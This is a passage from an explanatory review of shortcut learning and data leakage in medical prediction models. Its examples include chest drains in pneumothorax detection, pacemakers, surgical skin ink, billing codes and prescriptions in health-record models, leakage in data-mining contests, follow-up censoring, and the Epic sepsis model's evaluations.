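The formula can be used to check published results. If 80% of the pneumothorax films show a drain, the first study's subgroup scores should give an overall score of 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77, or about 0.91. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report 0.87, and rounding can't account for the difference. In the later annotations that Pedersen and colleagues used, 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax films in the NIH test set have a drain, or 63.5%. That share gives 0.88, which is compatible with 0.87 given the rounding in all three published scores.

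Working backward from the three scores gives a share of cases with drains between 53% and 65%. The 80% might describe a slightly different set of films, or the two groups of annotators might have disagreed about what counts as a drain. The first study also might not have compared both groups with the same negatives, in which case the formula doesn't apply. Whatever the explanation, the model did much worse on untreated patients. But if the lower share is right, those patients made up more than a third of the cases rather than a fifth.

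The results from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues fit the formula better. Half of the positives in their mixed test set had drains, so the overall score should be the plain average of the other two scores. That average is 0.807 on CheXpert, where they report 0.810, and 0.733 on NIH films, where they report 0.744. The mixed set contained only 150 films of each kind, so an exact match isn't expected.

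### Which negatives each study used

The choice of negatives can create or remove a gap without any change in the model. In the invented archive, where 45 of the 900 negatives have a drain, the rule that looks only for the drain would get these scores:

| Negatives used for the comparison | AUROC, treated | AUROC, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 for both groups | 0.975 | 0.475 |
| Only the 855 without a drain, for both groups | 1.00 | 0.50 |
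| The 45 with a drain for the treated, the 855 without for the untreated | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gap disappears in the last row, even though the rule still depends entirely on the drain, because a drain can't distinguish films when all of them have one or none do. A study that splits its negatives this way measures how well a model classifies films from the lung itself in each group. That is useful, but a small gap is then no evidence that the model doesn't rely on drains.

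| Study | Test films | Negatives | All | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | Apparently the same for both groups | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | Without drains, for both groups | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH | Without drains, for both groups | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Pedersen and colleagues | NIH | Apparently split by drain | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
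| Seah and colleagues | Australian clinics and MIMIC-CXR | Split by drain | 0.98 | Not reported | 0.99 |

The two studies that split their negatives by whether a drain was present were also the only two to find little or no gap. Sourget and colleagues may have split theirs too, since they produced drain labels for the negatives, but their description of the two groups mentions only patients with a pneumothorax.

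Scoring films with and without drains separately leaves out the pairs in which only one film has a drain, but the probe's accuracy on these can be roughly estimated from the MedCLIP study's published figures. In about half of the positive-negative pairs in the test set, both films have the same drain status, and the subgroup scores imply that the probe ranked 83% of those pairs correctly. To reach its overall score of 0.839, it must have ranked about 85% of the other pairs correctly.

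That is compatible with some reliance on drains but doesn't measure it. A shortcut would help in the two thirds of these mixed pairs where the patient with the pneumothorax has the drain and hurt in the other third, and the average combines both effects. The study doesn't report the most informative figure, which would be the AUROC for untreated pneumothorax patients against negatives who have a drain.

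The same concern applies to Seah and colleagues, but it matters less there. Their figure of 0.986 for untreated patients leaves out 179 films that show a drain but no simple pneumothorax. Even if all 179 had scored higher than every untreated pneumothorax, the AUROC for untreated patients against all the negatives would be 0.91, well above the 0.77 in the first study. The product therefore detected untreated pneumothoraces well on this test set.

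### Other explanations for the different gaps

A model can also do better on films with drains without using the drain as a shortcut, because the pneumothoraces that doctors drain tend to be larger and so easier to see. Seah and colleagues suggest size as a reason their product did better on tension pneumothorax than on simple pneumothorax. But a drain also lets the lung re-expand, so a film from the day after treatment may show less air around the lung than one from the day before. Which effect is larger depends on when a hospital takes its follow-up films. For this sort of reason, Weng, Pegios and colleagues warn in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) that subgroup comparisons alone can't confirm that a model has learned a shortcut.

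Seah and colleagues attribute their product's lack of a gap to its training on 124 findings. A network that has to report drains as a separate finding may learn to distinguish them from pneumothorax. As evidence, they cite that AUROC for simple pneumothorax fell most, by 0.013, for patients who weren't upright for the X-ray. Position was the only tested subgroup variable without its own label in training. They call this evidence circumstantial and point out that a pneumothorax is harder to see in a patient who is lying down anyway.

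Training on many findings is unlikely to be enough by itself. The network in the first drain study had learned 14 conditions at once and still had the largest gap, though drains weren't among its labels. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays. Four publicly available models, all trained for many findings, also gave higher scores to diseases that hadn't been added. Adding a lung mass, for instance, raised every model's scores for at least some unrelated conditions.

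Part of that rise may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when the researchers had asked for something else. They also didn't test drains. Still, their result makes it more plausible that, if labels are the explanation, the label for the drain itself helps. Nobody in these studies trained the same network with and without a drain label, which would be the direct test. Accurate training labels or a generally stronger model could explain the commercial result equally well.

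### Training with a controlled share of devices

Weng and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by controlling how strongly a device was associated with a disease. They trained a standard image network on each of several sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% (the balanced set) of the positive images contained the device. They then tested each network on one set with the same skew as its training data and on another in which the device was equally common with and without the disease. They did this for drains and pneumothorax in the NIH collection, pacemakers and an enlarged heart in CheXpert, and rulers beside malignant skin lesions in the ISIC 2018 collection.

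| Device and diagnosis | Positives with device in training | AUROC, same skew | AUROC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 |

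When the association was perfect, the networks scored almost flawlessly on data with the same skew but lost 0.28 to 0.40 on balanced data. No real archive is that extreme. The 75% rows are closer to the drain shares of 63.5% and 80% in the NIH films, and the losses there were much smaller. The drain network's score was inflated by 0.14 on skewed data, but on balanced data it did no worse than the network with balanced training (0.73 against 0.71). The pacemaker network lost 0.02 and the ruler network lost 0.03.

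However, a balanced test set understates the harm to untreated patients. The device points to the right answer in as many pairs as it points to the wrong one, so a network that relies on it has gains on some pairs that offset its losses on others. For patients who have the disease but no device, this reliance can only make the network less accurate, and the table gives no separate score for them.

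The researchers use AUROC only as an indicator. They note that if films with a pacemaker also tend to carry a particular text marker, the scores aren't enough to tell which of the two the network has learned. Their main method was to digitally erase the device from an image and see whether the prediction changed. Predictions changed most for the networks with the most skewed training data.

### Pacemakers

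A pacemaker is an implanted device that regulates the heartbeat, and its case and wires are easy to see on an X-ray. Radiologists diagnose cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, by comparing the greatest width of the heart with that of the chest, and a ratio below one half is normal. People with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker, so a model can predict cardiomegaly from the device instead of the heart's size.

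The results in the table are the strongest evidence on pacemakers. They show that a network will learn to use the device if it is associated strongly enough with the condition in the training data. But the researchers chose the proportions in that data, so the results don't show how much a network trained on an ordinary archive relies on pacemakers.

Other work is more suggestive than conclusive. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that, in CheXpert, pacemakers are more common on films with cardiomegaly than on those of healthy patients. They trained networks to detect cardiomegaly and found that they could pick out the films with a pacemaker from activity in the later layers, including some where human annotators had missed the pacemaker. But a network can represent a pacemaker without using it for the diagnosis, and when the researchers measured how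 a shortcut affected accuracy in CheXpert, they used an artificial increase in brightness rather than pacemakers.

In *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mashhaditafreshi, Tariq and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on combined CheXpert and NIH films and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The AUROC for cardiomegaly fell from 0.88 on films from the training collections to 0.73–0.74 on MIMIC-CXR. A radiologist who reviewed a random sample of the errors observed that the pacemaker was "closely tied with Cardiomegaly for both models". The paper gives no count of errors with and without a pacemaker. All the misjudged films printed in the paper were borderline by the radiologist's measurement, which is a simpler explanation for those errors.

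*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) uses pacemakers and congestive heart failure to introduce the problem of skewed data, but its main result concerns age. With standard training, a network that learned to diagnose heart failure from films skewed toward patients over 63 had an AUROC of only 0.66. This result makes a similar failure with pacemakers plausible but does not measure it.

The simple comparison that exists for drains is missing for pacemakers. It would test a model trained on an ordinary archive and report its AUROC separately for patients with an enlarged heart who have a pacemaker and those who don't, using the same negatives for both groups.

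### Ink, rulers and bandages on skin

The violet surgical ink around a suspicious mole is a suspicion trace. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues studied how the ink affected a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe.

The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, even for harmless moles. As a result, the network mistook more harmless moles for melanoma and its specificity fell significantly, according to Healio's news report on the study, *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019). Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that adding marks to an image in this experiment could reverse the network's answer. The experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than most of the drain studies, because adding ink changes the picture without changing the mole, whereas treated and untreated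 pneumothorax patients may differ in many other ways.

A model that relies on drains errs mainly by missing disease, whereas the harm measured in the ink study was false alarms for benign moles that had caught a doctor's attention. A network that had learned to expect ink might also give lower scores to unmarked melanomas, but the reported results cover only the false alarms.

The effect of surgical ink depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that distinguished melanomas confined to the top layer of the skin from those that had grown deeper. Its developers kept the images with surgical markings. They reasoned that ink could not distinguish harmless lesions from dangerous ones, because every lesion in their data had needed removal and none was benign. They acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors outline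 thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often, which would let the network use ink as a clue to invasion.

Rulers had a milder effect in the experiment by Weng and colleagues. When 75% of the malignant lesions in training had a ruler beside them, the balanced score was 0.82, compared with 0.85 after balanced training. Pahde and colleagues trained a network on a later, uncontrolled version of the same skin collection. When they grouped the melanoma images by how the network reached its prediction, images with rulers formed their own cluster. The network therefore treated these images differently, but the clustering doesn't show how many diagnoses depended on the ruler.

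In the same collection, adhesive bandages appear mostly beside benign lesions. A network that had learned this association could give a melanoma next to a bandage a falsely low risk score. Whether a trace of care raises or lowers the predicted risk depends on which patients in the archive received that kind of care.

### Metal in bones

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied orthopedic hardware, such as the plates and screws used to repair fractures, in MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays with each case labeled "normal" or "abnormal". They trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUROC was 0.91 for abnormal cases overall, 0.98 for those with hardware, and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, which is subtler and was often labeled normal.

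This resembles the result for drains, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut, because MURA counts hardware as an abnormality. A network that calls a film abnormal because it shows a metal plate is doing what it was trained to do. The AUROC of 0.91 would mislead only if a hospital took it as a measure of how well the network finds new injuries, and even then the distortion would be small. Hardware appears in 11% of the abnormal cases. If all abnormal cases were compared with the same normal ones, the AUROC for the other 89% would be about 0.90.

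## How do models built on health records pick up drugs, orders and billing codes?

An image classifier has to learn to recognize a chest drain from pixels, but a model built on health records receives prescriptions and billing codes as named inputs. Developers who supply thousands of these inputs may not notice that some of them reveal whether a patient has the condition the model is meant to predict.

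### Blood pressure drugs as predictors of high blood pressure

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, predicted who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension (high blood pressure) in the coming year. Their records covered almost 95% of Maine's population. They built the model on 823,627 people, using 2013 records to predict 2014 diagnoses, and tested it on 680,810 people one year later. They used XGBoost, which adds up the scores of many small decision trees. The model's AUROC was 0.917 on the data used to build it and 0.870 on the later data, while earlier hypertension models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81.

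The procedure kept 169 of more than 15,000 candidate inputs, and 98 of the 169 were prescriptions. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, checked the ranking of inputs in the paper's appendix and found that five of the top six were common drugs for high blood pressure (lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan).

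People can take hypertension drugs without having a hypertension code in their records. A doctor may have prescribed the drug and never entered the diagnosis, or may have entered it years ago in a system outside the database. Ye and colleagues excluded everyone with an earlier hypertension diagnosis, but not those already taking drugs for it. Someone who had taken lisinopril for years could therefore count as free of hypertension in 2013 and as a new case in 2014, when a doctor entered the code.

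The paper's figures fit this explanation. In the first group, 11.2% of people received a "new" diagnosis within a year, which seems high when nearly half of them were under 35. In the later group, the model placed 41,329 people in its highest risk category. Of these, 51% received the diagnosis within a year and 21% within three months, whereas a steady rate would have given about 16% in three months. A backlog of old cases could explain the extra early diagnoses, but so could a mixture of higher and lower risks within the category.

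Elsewhere in the study, Ye and colleagues deliberately inferred diagnoses from drugs. Privacy rules blocked access to mental health records, so they used psychiatric prescriptions as stand-ins for depression, anxiety and schizophrenia.

The drugs can't account for the whole score. Age was a strong predictor, and 89% of people in the lowest risk category were under 35. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUROC was only 0.744. Some of the listed drugs also treat heart failure or angina, so a prescription may reflect a real risk factor instead of undiagnosed hypertension.

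Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the model's AUROC with the leak corrected. The journal invited the hypertension paper's corresponding author to reply but received no response, so it is unknown how much the leak inflated the AUROC. The model was already in use in Maine when the hypertension paper was published.

The critics did measure a similar effect in other data. They predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, with and without mechanical ventilation as an input. Ventilation usually begins only after a patient enters intensive care. Removing that input lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the positive predictive value from 0.49 to 0.17.

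*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reports an AUROC of about 0.77 for 13,519 men who were free of hypertension at the start. The study looked ten years ahead, so this isn't a corrected version of the Maine result. It also identified new cases from records of blood pressure drugs being dispensed, and signs of contact with health care were among the model's leading predictors. The model may therefore partly predict which men see a doctor often enough to get a prescription.

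### Diagnoses that arrive late

A drug can appear in a patient's record before the diagnosis, mainly because doctors don't record every disease as soon as it begins. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured this shortfall using UK Biobank, a British research project that tested every participant's blood at enrollment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to.

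Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes or its treatment. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anemia. Of the people first recorded as diabetic in the year after enrollment, 48% already had diabetic blood sugar when they enrolled. A model that forecast the diagnosis in those 48% would have been detecting existing disease.

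One abnormal blood value isn't a diagnosis, and some values return to normal. When the project retested 452 people who had been in the anemic range and still had no diagnosis, only 26% remained in that range. This objection applies less to the diabetes figures, because 81% of the people without a recorded diagnosis received one, or a diabetes drug, within five years.

Jeong and colleagues then trained models on the same inputs but different labels, and used each one to select a tenth of the undiagnosed people for testing. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal values than models trained on the blood tests. For anemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who were anemic at enrollment. Testing a model against the following year's codes, as the Maine study did, can therefore favor a model that predicts doctors'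 behavior over one that finds disease.

Many models described as predictive don't forecast disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* examined 169 studies and found that 122 dealt with disease already present, while only 46 included a clear forecast.

### Predicting death from the bill

Billing codes assigned late cause a different problem when a model uses them as inputs. Ramadan and colleagues tested how well a model could "predict" death in hospital from only the billing codes of the same stay. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Patients died in 8,417 (2.0%) of those admissions.

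The researchers left out vital signs, laboratory values and drugs, and tested the models on later admissions of patients who weren't in the training data. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each code, had an AUROC of 0.976. Random forest and XGBoost, which are both based on decision trees, had AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.973.

The table lists some of the most influential codes. An odds ratio of 98 means that the odds of death are 98 times as high with the code as without it, if the other codes are the same. The ranks come from the tree-based models, which order codes by how much they contribute to the predictions.

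| Code | Odds ratio | Rank (random forest, XGBoost) | What the code records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate status | – | 2nd, 1st | A decision about treatment |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 1st, 4th | A decision about treatment |
| Brain death | 113 | – | The death itself |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | – | Often the dying, sometimes the reason for admission |
| Acute respiratory failure | – | 4th, 2nd | Severe illness at any point in the stay |
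| Bleeding around the brain with deep coma | 390 | – | Severe illness, possibly present on arrival |

Do-not-resuscitate and palliative care codes are treatment traces. Doctors usually turn to palliative care when they expect a patient to die or see little hope of a cure, so the code largely reflects their prognosis. The decision can also affect the outcome, since staff won't try to restart the heart of a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order. Even if a model used such an order only after a doctor had entered it, the prediction would add little to what the staff already knew. A brain death code is useless as a predictor at any time because it records the outcome.

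The decision codes probably contribute more to the AUROC than the brain death code does. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 83 to 116 for palliative care and 13 to 948 for brain death, which suggests that far fewer patients had the brain death code. A rare code can have a very large odds ratio and still affect few predictions.

The code for a superficial injury to the cornea, the 17th most influential feature in XGBoost, is harder to explain. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor problems like this when a patient is stable, so the code would indicate a low risk. But the ranking doesn't show whether a code raises or lowers the predicted risk, and deeply sedated patients can also injure their corneas because their eyes don't close fully.

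Some codes don't depend on hindsight, but the study didn't include a comparison model limited to codes from earlier stays, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.976 depends on hindsight.

To find out how common the practice is, the researchers reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnostic codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases includes a warning against doing so. The researchers did not estimate how much each study's results would change without the codes.

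Billing codes can also make poor labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) traced the source of the eight disease labels in a set of chest X-rays linked to health records. A keyword search of billing code titles from each patient's last listed admission reproduced nearly all of the labels, but the hospital had often taken the X-ray during a different admission. Applying the same search to the right admission changed at least one label for 36.8% of the X-rays.

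The search also didn't account for what the titles meant. Only 11.1% of the patients labeled positive for tuberculosis had a diagnosis of the disease, while the others had a skin test reaction or a history of tuberculosis. The most frequent match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture. A model trained on such labels would partly learn to identify patients who had been screened or had once been ill.

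Clinicians may enter the code for a suicide attempt again at later visits about the same attempt. A model that uses earlier codes to predict new attempts can then score well by predicting these repeats. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* concludes that such models may be highly susceptible to leakage, and proposes a rule for recognizing repeats from the clinical setting and the time between codes.

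### How much clinicians' actions reveal

Orders and prescriptions are more justifiable inputs than discharge codes because they exist while the patient is still in the hospital. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how much a model could predict from them without any measurement of the patient's body. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The inputs were basic facts about the patient and the provider, and everything the hospital charged for on the first day.

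For example, one heart attack patient's list included two troponin tests (without their results), a heart tracing, aspirin and heparin (a drug against blood clots).

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The figures for full records come from an earlier study by other researchers, whose models also used notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The charges model's improvement over the chance score of 0.5 was 78% to 89% as large as theirs, even though it used only data from the calendar day of admission. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., that meant half an hour of data, compared with a full 24 hours in the other study.

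Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues infer that much of the accuracy of models using full records may come from what clinicians already suspect. They propose that a model should beat the scores achieved with charges alone before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two kinds of model use the same information. A troponin order and a troponin level may each help to predict death, and a model with both could rely mainly on the level. The studies also used different patients, and the full-record study covered only two hospitals. The charges account for only part of the predictive performance, because models given only patient and provider details achieved most of it.

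In the same study, a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than one trained on all admissions, which supports the inference more directly. The same order can mean different things for different illnesses, so a doctor's diagnosis makes later orders easier to interpret. A model that depends on orders therefore also depends on a correct earlier diagnosis.

### Leakage in data-mining contests

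Contest organizers had run into these problems more than a decade earlier. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) describe how they won two contests in 2008 partly by exploiting leaks.

Entrants in KDD Cup 2008 had to find breast cancer in data from mammograms. Of the 1,712 patients in the training data, 118 had cancer. The winners noticed that the patient numbers fell into separate ranges. Of the 254 patients numbered below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% of the 414 numbered between 100,000 and 500,000. The highest range began with a block of 21 patients, 18 of whom had cancer. The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. The numbers showed which batch a patient came from, and the pattern held in the test data too.

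The other contest, run by the professional society INFORMS, is closer to the problem of treatment traces. Entrants had to identify patients who had caught pneumonia in the hospital. The organizers deleted the pneumonia codes but left the rest of each record unchanged. Some patients had no other diagnosis, so their entries were still marked as having a medical condition but listed none. In the test data, every entry like this was a pneumonia case.

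This leak alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, more than the runner-up's 0.83. The winning entry reached 0.88, and it did just as well without the input its team had built to exploit the leak. The team's software, which generated inputs automatically from the linked tables, had apparently produced other inputs that captured the same leak. Deleting the obvious codes therefore didn't hide the diagnosis, and a team could have benefited from the leak without knowing it.

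*Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Kaufman and colleagues, generalizes from such experiences and defines leakage as any information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Rosset and colleagues note that even the patient numbers were not a clear-cut case. A model could reasonably use them if they reflected a region where cancer is more common, but not if patients got their numbers because they had cancer.

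Hospital developers can easily overlook leaks, which contest entrants look for because they want to win. *controlling leaks*, an article on a statistics education site, describes a prostate cancer model with a very effective input called PROSSURG, which recorded whether the patient had undergone prostate surgery. The mistake is obvious once someone spells out the name, but such a model may have thousands of inputs with similarly abbreviated names.

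### Clues in times and missing tests

Records can leak the outcome even when no input looks suspicious. Lasko and colleagues describe a common case, in which developers keep the whole stay for patients without a complication but only the data from admission until onset for those who develop one. Events that typically happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then occur mostly in the first group's records, so they leak the outcome, as does the time since admission.

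Time stamps can make information seem available earlier than it was. Suppose a nurse gives a drug at 2 p.m. and enters it at 6 p.m., listing 2 p.m. as the time of the event. A developer using old records to test a model's predictions at 3 p.m. would include the drug, but a live model wouldn't have it yet. Ramadan and colleagues warn that many time stamps imperfectly reflect when information became known, and recommend using the time the record system stored each entry.

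A missing test can be as informative as a result, because it may mean that nobody was worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a case in which patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were, on average, more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. The doctor's reason for ordering the test was apparently more informative than the result.

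Similarly, in the UK Biobank study, among people with diabetic blood sugar at enrollment, 99% of those who had had the relevant blood test in the previous year already had a diabetes record, compared with 39% of those who hadn't. Much of this difference must reflect care after diagnosis, since doctors regularly test people with diabetes, but a model can still use the presence of the test as a predictor.

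Filling in missing values doesn't remove this clue if other inputs still reflect how many tests a patient had. Ye and colleagues estimated missing values from similar patients, but they also gave their model measures of health care use. The number of laboratory tests in the past year rose steadily from the lowest risk category to the highest.

### Follow-up time as a clue

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, describe a leak caused by the date a study stops collecting outcomes. Suppose a study includes 1,000 old mammograms with ten years of follow-up and 1,000 recent ones with two years, and every woman has a 1% chance of cancer each year. To test five-year predictions, researchers compare women who developed cancer within five years with women known to have stayed cancer-free for longer.

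The old mammograms include about 50 cancers and 950 cancer-free women. The recent ones include about 20 cancers and no cancer-free women, because none of the women in that group have been followed for five years. A model that uses only whether a mammogram is old or recent, and scores recent ones higher, ranks those 20 cancers above every cancer-free woman and ties the other 50 cancers with the cancer-free women. Its AUROC is (20 + 25) / 70, or 0.64, although it has no information about anyone's risk.

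The researchers confirmed this in simulations, where a model whose inputs revealed the date but nothing about risk had a five-year AUROC of about 0.74. When everyone had longer follow-up, the AUROC fell to 0.50.

They then studied 25,511 real mammograms taken between 2013 and August 2020. A network could estimate the year from the image fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. When outcome data stopped in August 2020, the date alone predicted the five-year label with an AUROC of 0.96, and a network trained to predict cancer reached 0.86. The researchers then extended the follow-up to August 2025 and trained the same kind of network again. The date now barely predicted the label, with an AUROC of 0.55, and the network's AUROC fell to 0.68.

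Longer follow-up also changed which women counted as cases and which as cancer-free, which could explain part of that drop. So the researchers compared pairs of mammograms with the same outcome and similar follow-up. The original network gave the later mammogram the higher risk in 58% of pairs, and the retrained one did so in 49%. The original network apparently used the date, though not heavily.

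The date of a health record can be easier to infer than the date of a mammogram. American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the ICD codes in October 2015, so the format of a code shows roughly when someone entered it. Ye et al. and Ramadan et al. converted the newer codes to the older format, which removes this clue, but new drugs and changes in testing could still indicate the date.

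### Clinical notes and language models

Written notes can contain all of these clues. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) warns that notes may reflect care plans and the expected time of discharge, and that models can learn these as shortcuts. If a doctor writes that a patient's daughter will collect him on Friday, a model can predict the discharge without any information about his recovery.

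*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes the usual precautions. Developers filter notes by time stamp, leave out discharge summaries and delete explicit discharge terms. These steps don't reliably catch indirect hints. The sentence about the daughter would pass all three. It would be legitimately available at the time of prediction, but it reveals more about the staff's plan than about the patient's condition.

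Large language models make it even harder to delete traces of treatment, because they have already learned from general text what common drugs are for. A language model can infer hypertension from lisinopril on a single medication list, while the Maine model had to learn that association from patient data.

*Leveraging LLMs for Predicting Unknown Diagnoses from Clinical Notes* (2025) treats this kind of inference as a useful skill. Because diagnosis lists are often incomplete, the study tests whether language models can work out unlisted diagnoses from a patient's notes and match them to the prescribed drugs. Experts identified the test set's 240 pairs of drugs and diagnoses in 20 notes. A model with this skill could also infer a diagnosis that a developer had removed from the notes if the drugs were left in. A test on 20 notes can't show how often this happens in practice, and it doesn't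 measure how much a prediction model's accuracy would fall without the medication list.

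## Did the Epic sepsis model see sepsis before clinicians did?

Sepsis provides the clearest test of whether a model built on health records can detect a condition before doctors do. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Early sepsis is hard to distinguish from an infection that needs only antibiotics at home.

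Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. It is less clear how quickly treatment must start. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends antibiotics within one hour, while the US Medicare agency allows three, and that the studies comparing such targets are of low quality. The targets have also led emergency departments to give antibiotics to people who have no infection. A warning system therefore has to alert doctors early, but it can do harm if its alerts are often wrong.

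### How Epic built the first version

Epic Systems sells electronic record software that, according to its chief executive, serves 54% of patients in the United States (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The first version is a penalized logistic regression, which keeps the input weights small during training so that the model doesn't fit chance details. According to *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023), Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations between 2013 and 2015. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory values, earlier illnesses and procedures, but also orders for common types of antibiotics. The model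 scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommends one between 5 and 8.

Epic used billing codes to decide which patients in the training data had sepsis. It set the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, objected that this trains a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. Patients whose sepsis clinicians missed would usually have had no sepsis code, so the training data would have counted them as patients without sepsis.

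### The 2021 evaluation in Michigan

Singh helped lead the first large outside evaluation, which covered more than 38,000 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis.

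The researchers also examined how often doctors could have learned something new from the model. It flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. These patients made up 7% of all septic patients.

Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, 660 had received timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% had too. The model therefore flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly and only 21% of the others. Reliance on doctors' orders would produce such a difference, but patients whom doctors treat late may also have fainter signs of sepsis, which would make them harder for any model to find.

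An Epic spokesperson replied that the system had helped save thousands of lives, and that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. The threshold can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on it, and Michigan's threshold of 6 is within the range Epic recommends. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong and attributes the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset.

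### When the alert would have come

Schertz and colleagues studied timing directly in 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals. An antibiotic order raises the model's score by an unknown amount. To exclude this effect, they set their reference point 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

Among 1,324 patients with confirmed sepsis not caused by COVID-19, the score reached 8 by the reference point in only 261 (19.7%). It reached 8 later in another 65.5% and never did in the rest. Among all patients whose score reached 8, the median time was 68 minutes after the reference point.

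SIRS, an older checklist, did better on timing. It counts a patient as positive if at least two of four signs (temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells) are abnormal. It was positive by the reference point in 43.3% of the septic patients. But SIRS flags most patients, so it will naturally flag many of them early. It was positive at some time in 58% of the patients without sepsis, compared with 27% for the Epic model.

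### Moving the cut-off to the first order

Kamran and colleagues made timing the basis of a general evaluation method. They used 77,582 adult hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They counted patients as septic if they met either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition or the Medicare agency's.

The researchers then found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. Antibiotics and fluids are treatment traces, while orders for the two tests are suspicion traces, but the main analysis treats all four as signs that a clinician had recognized possible sepsis.

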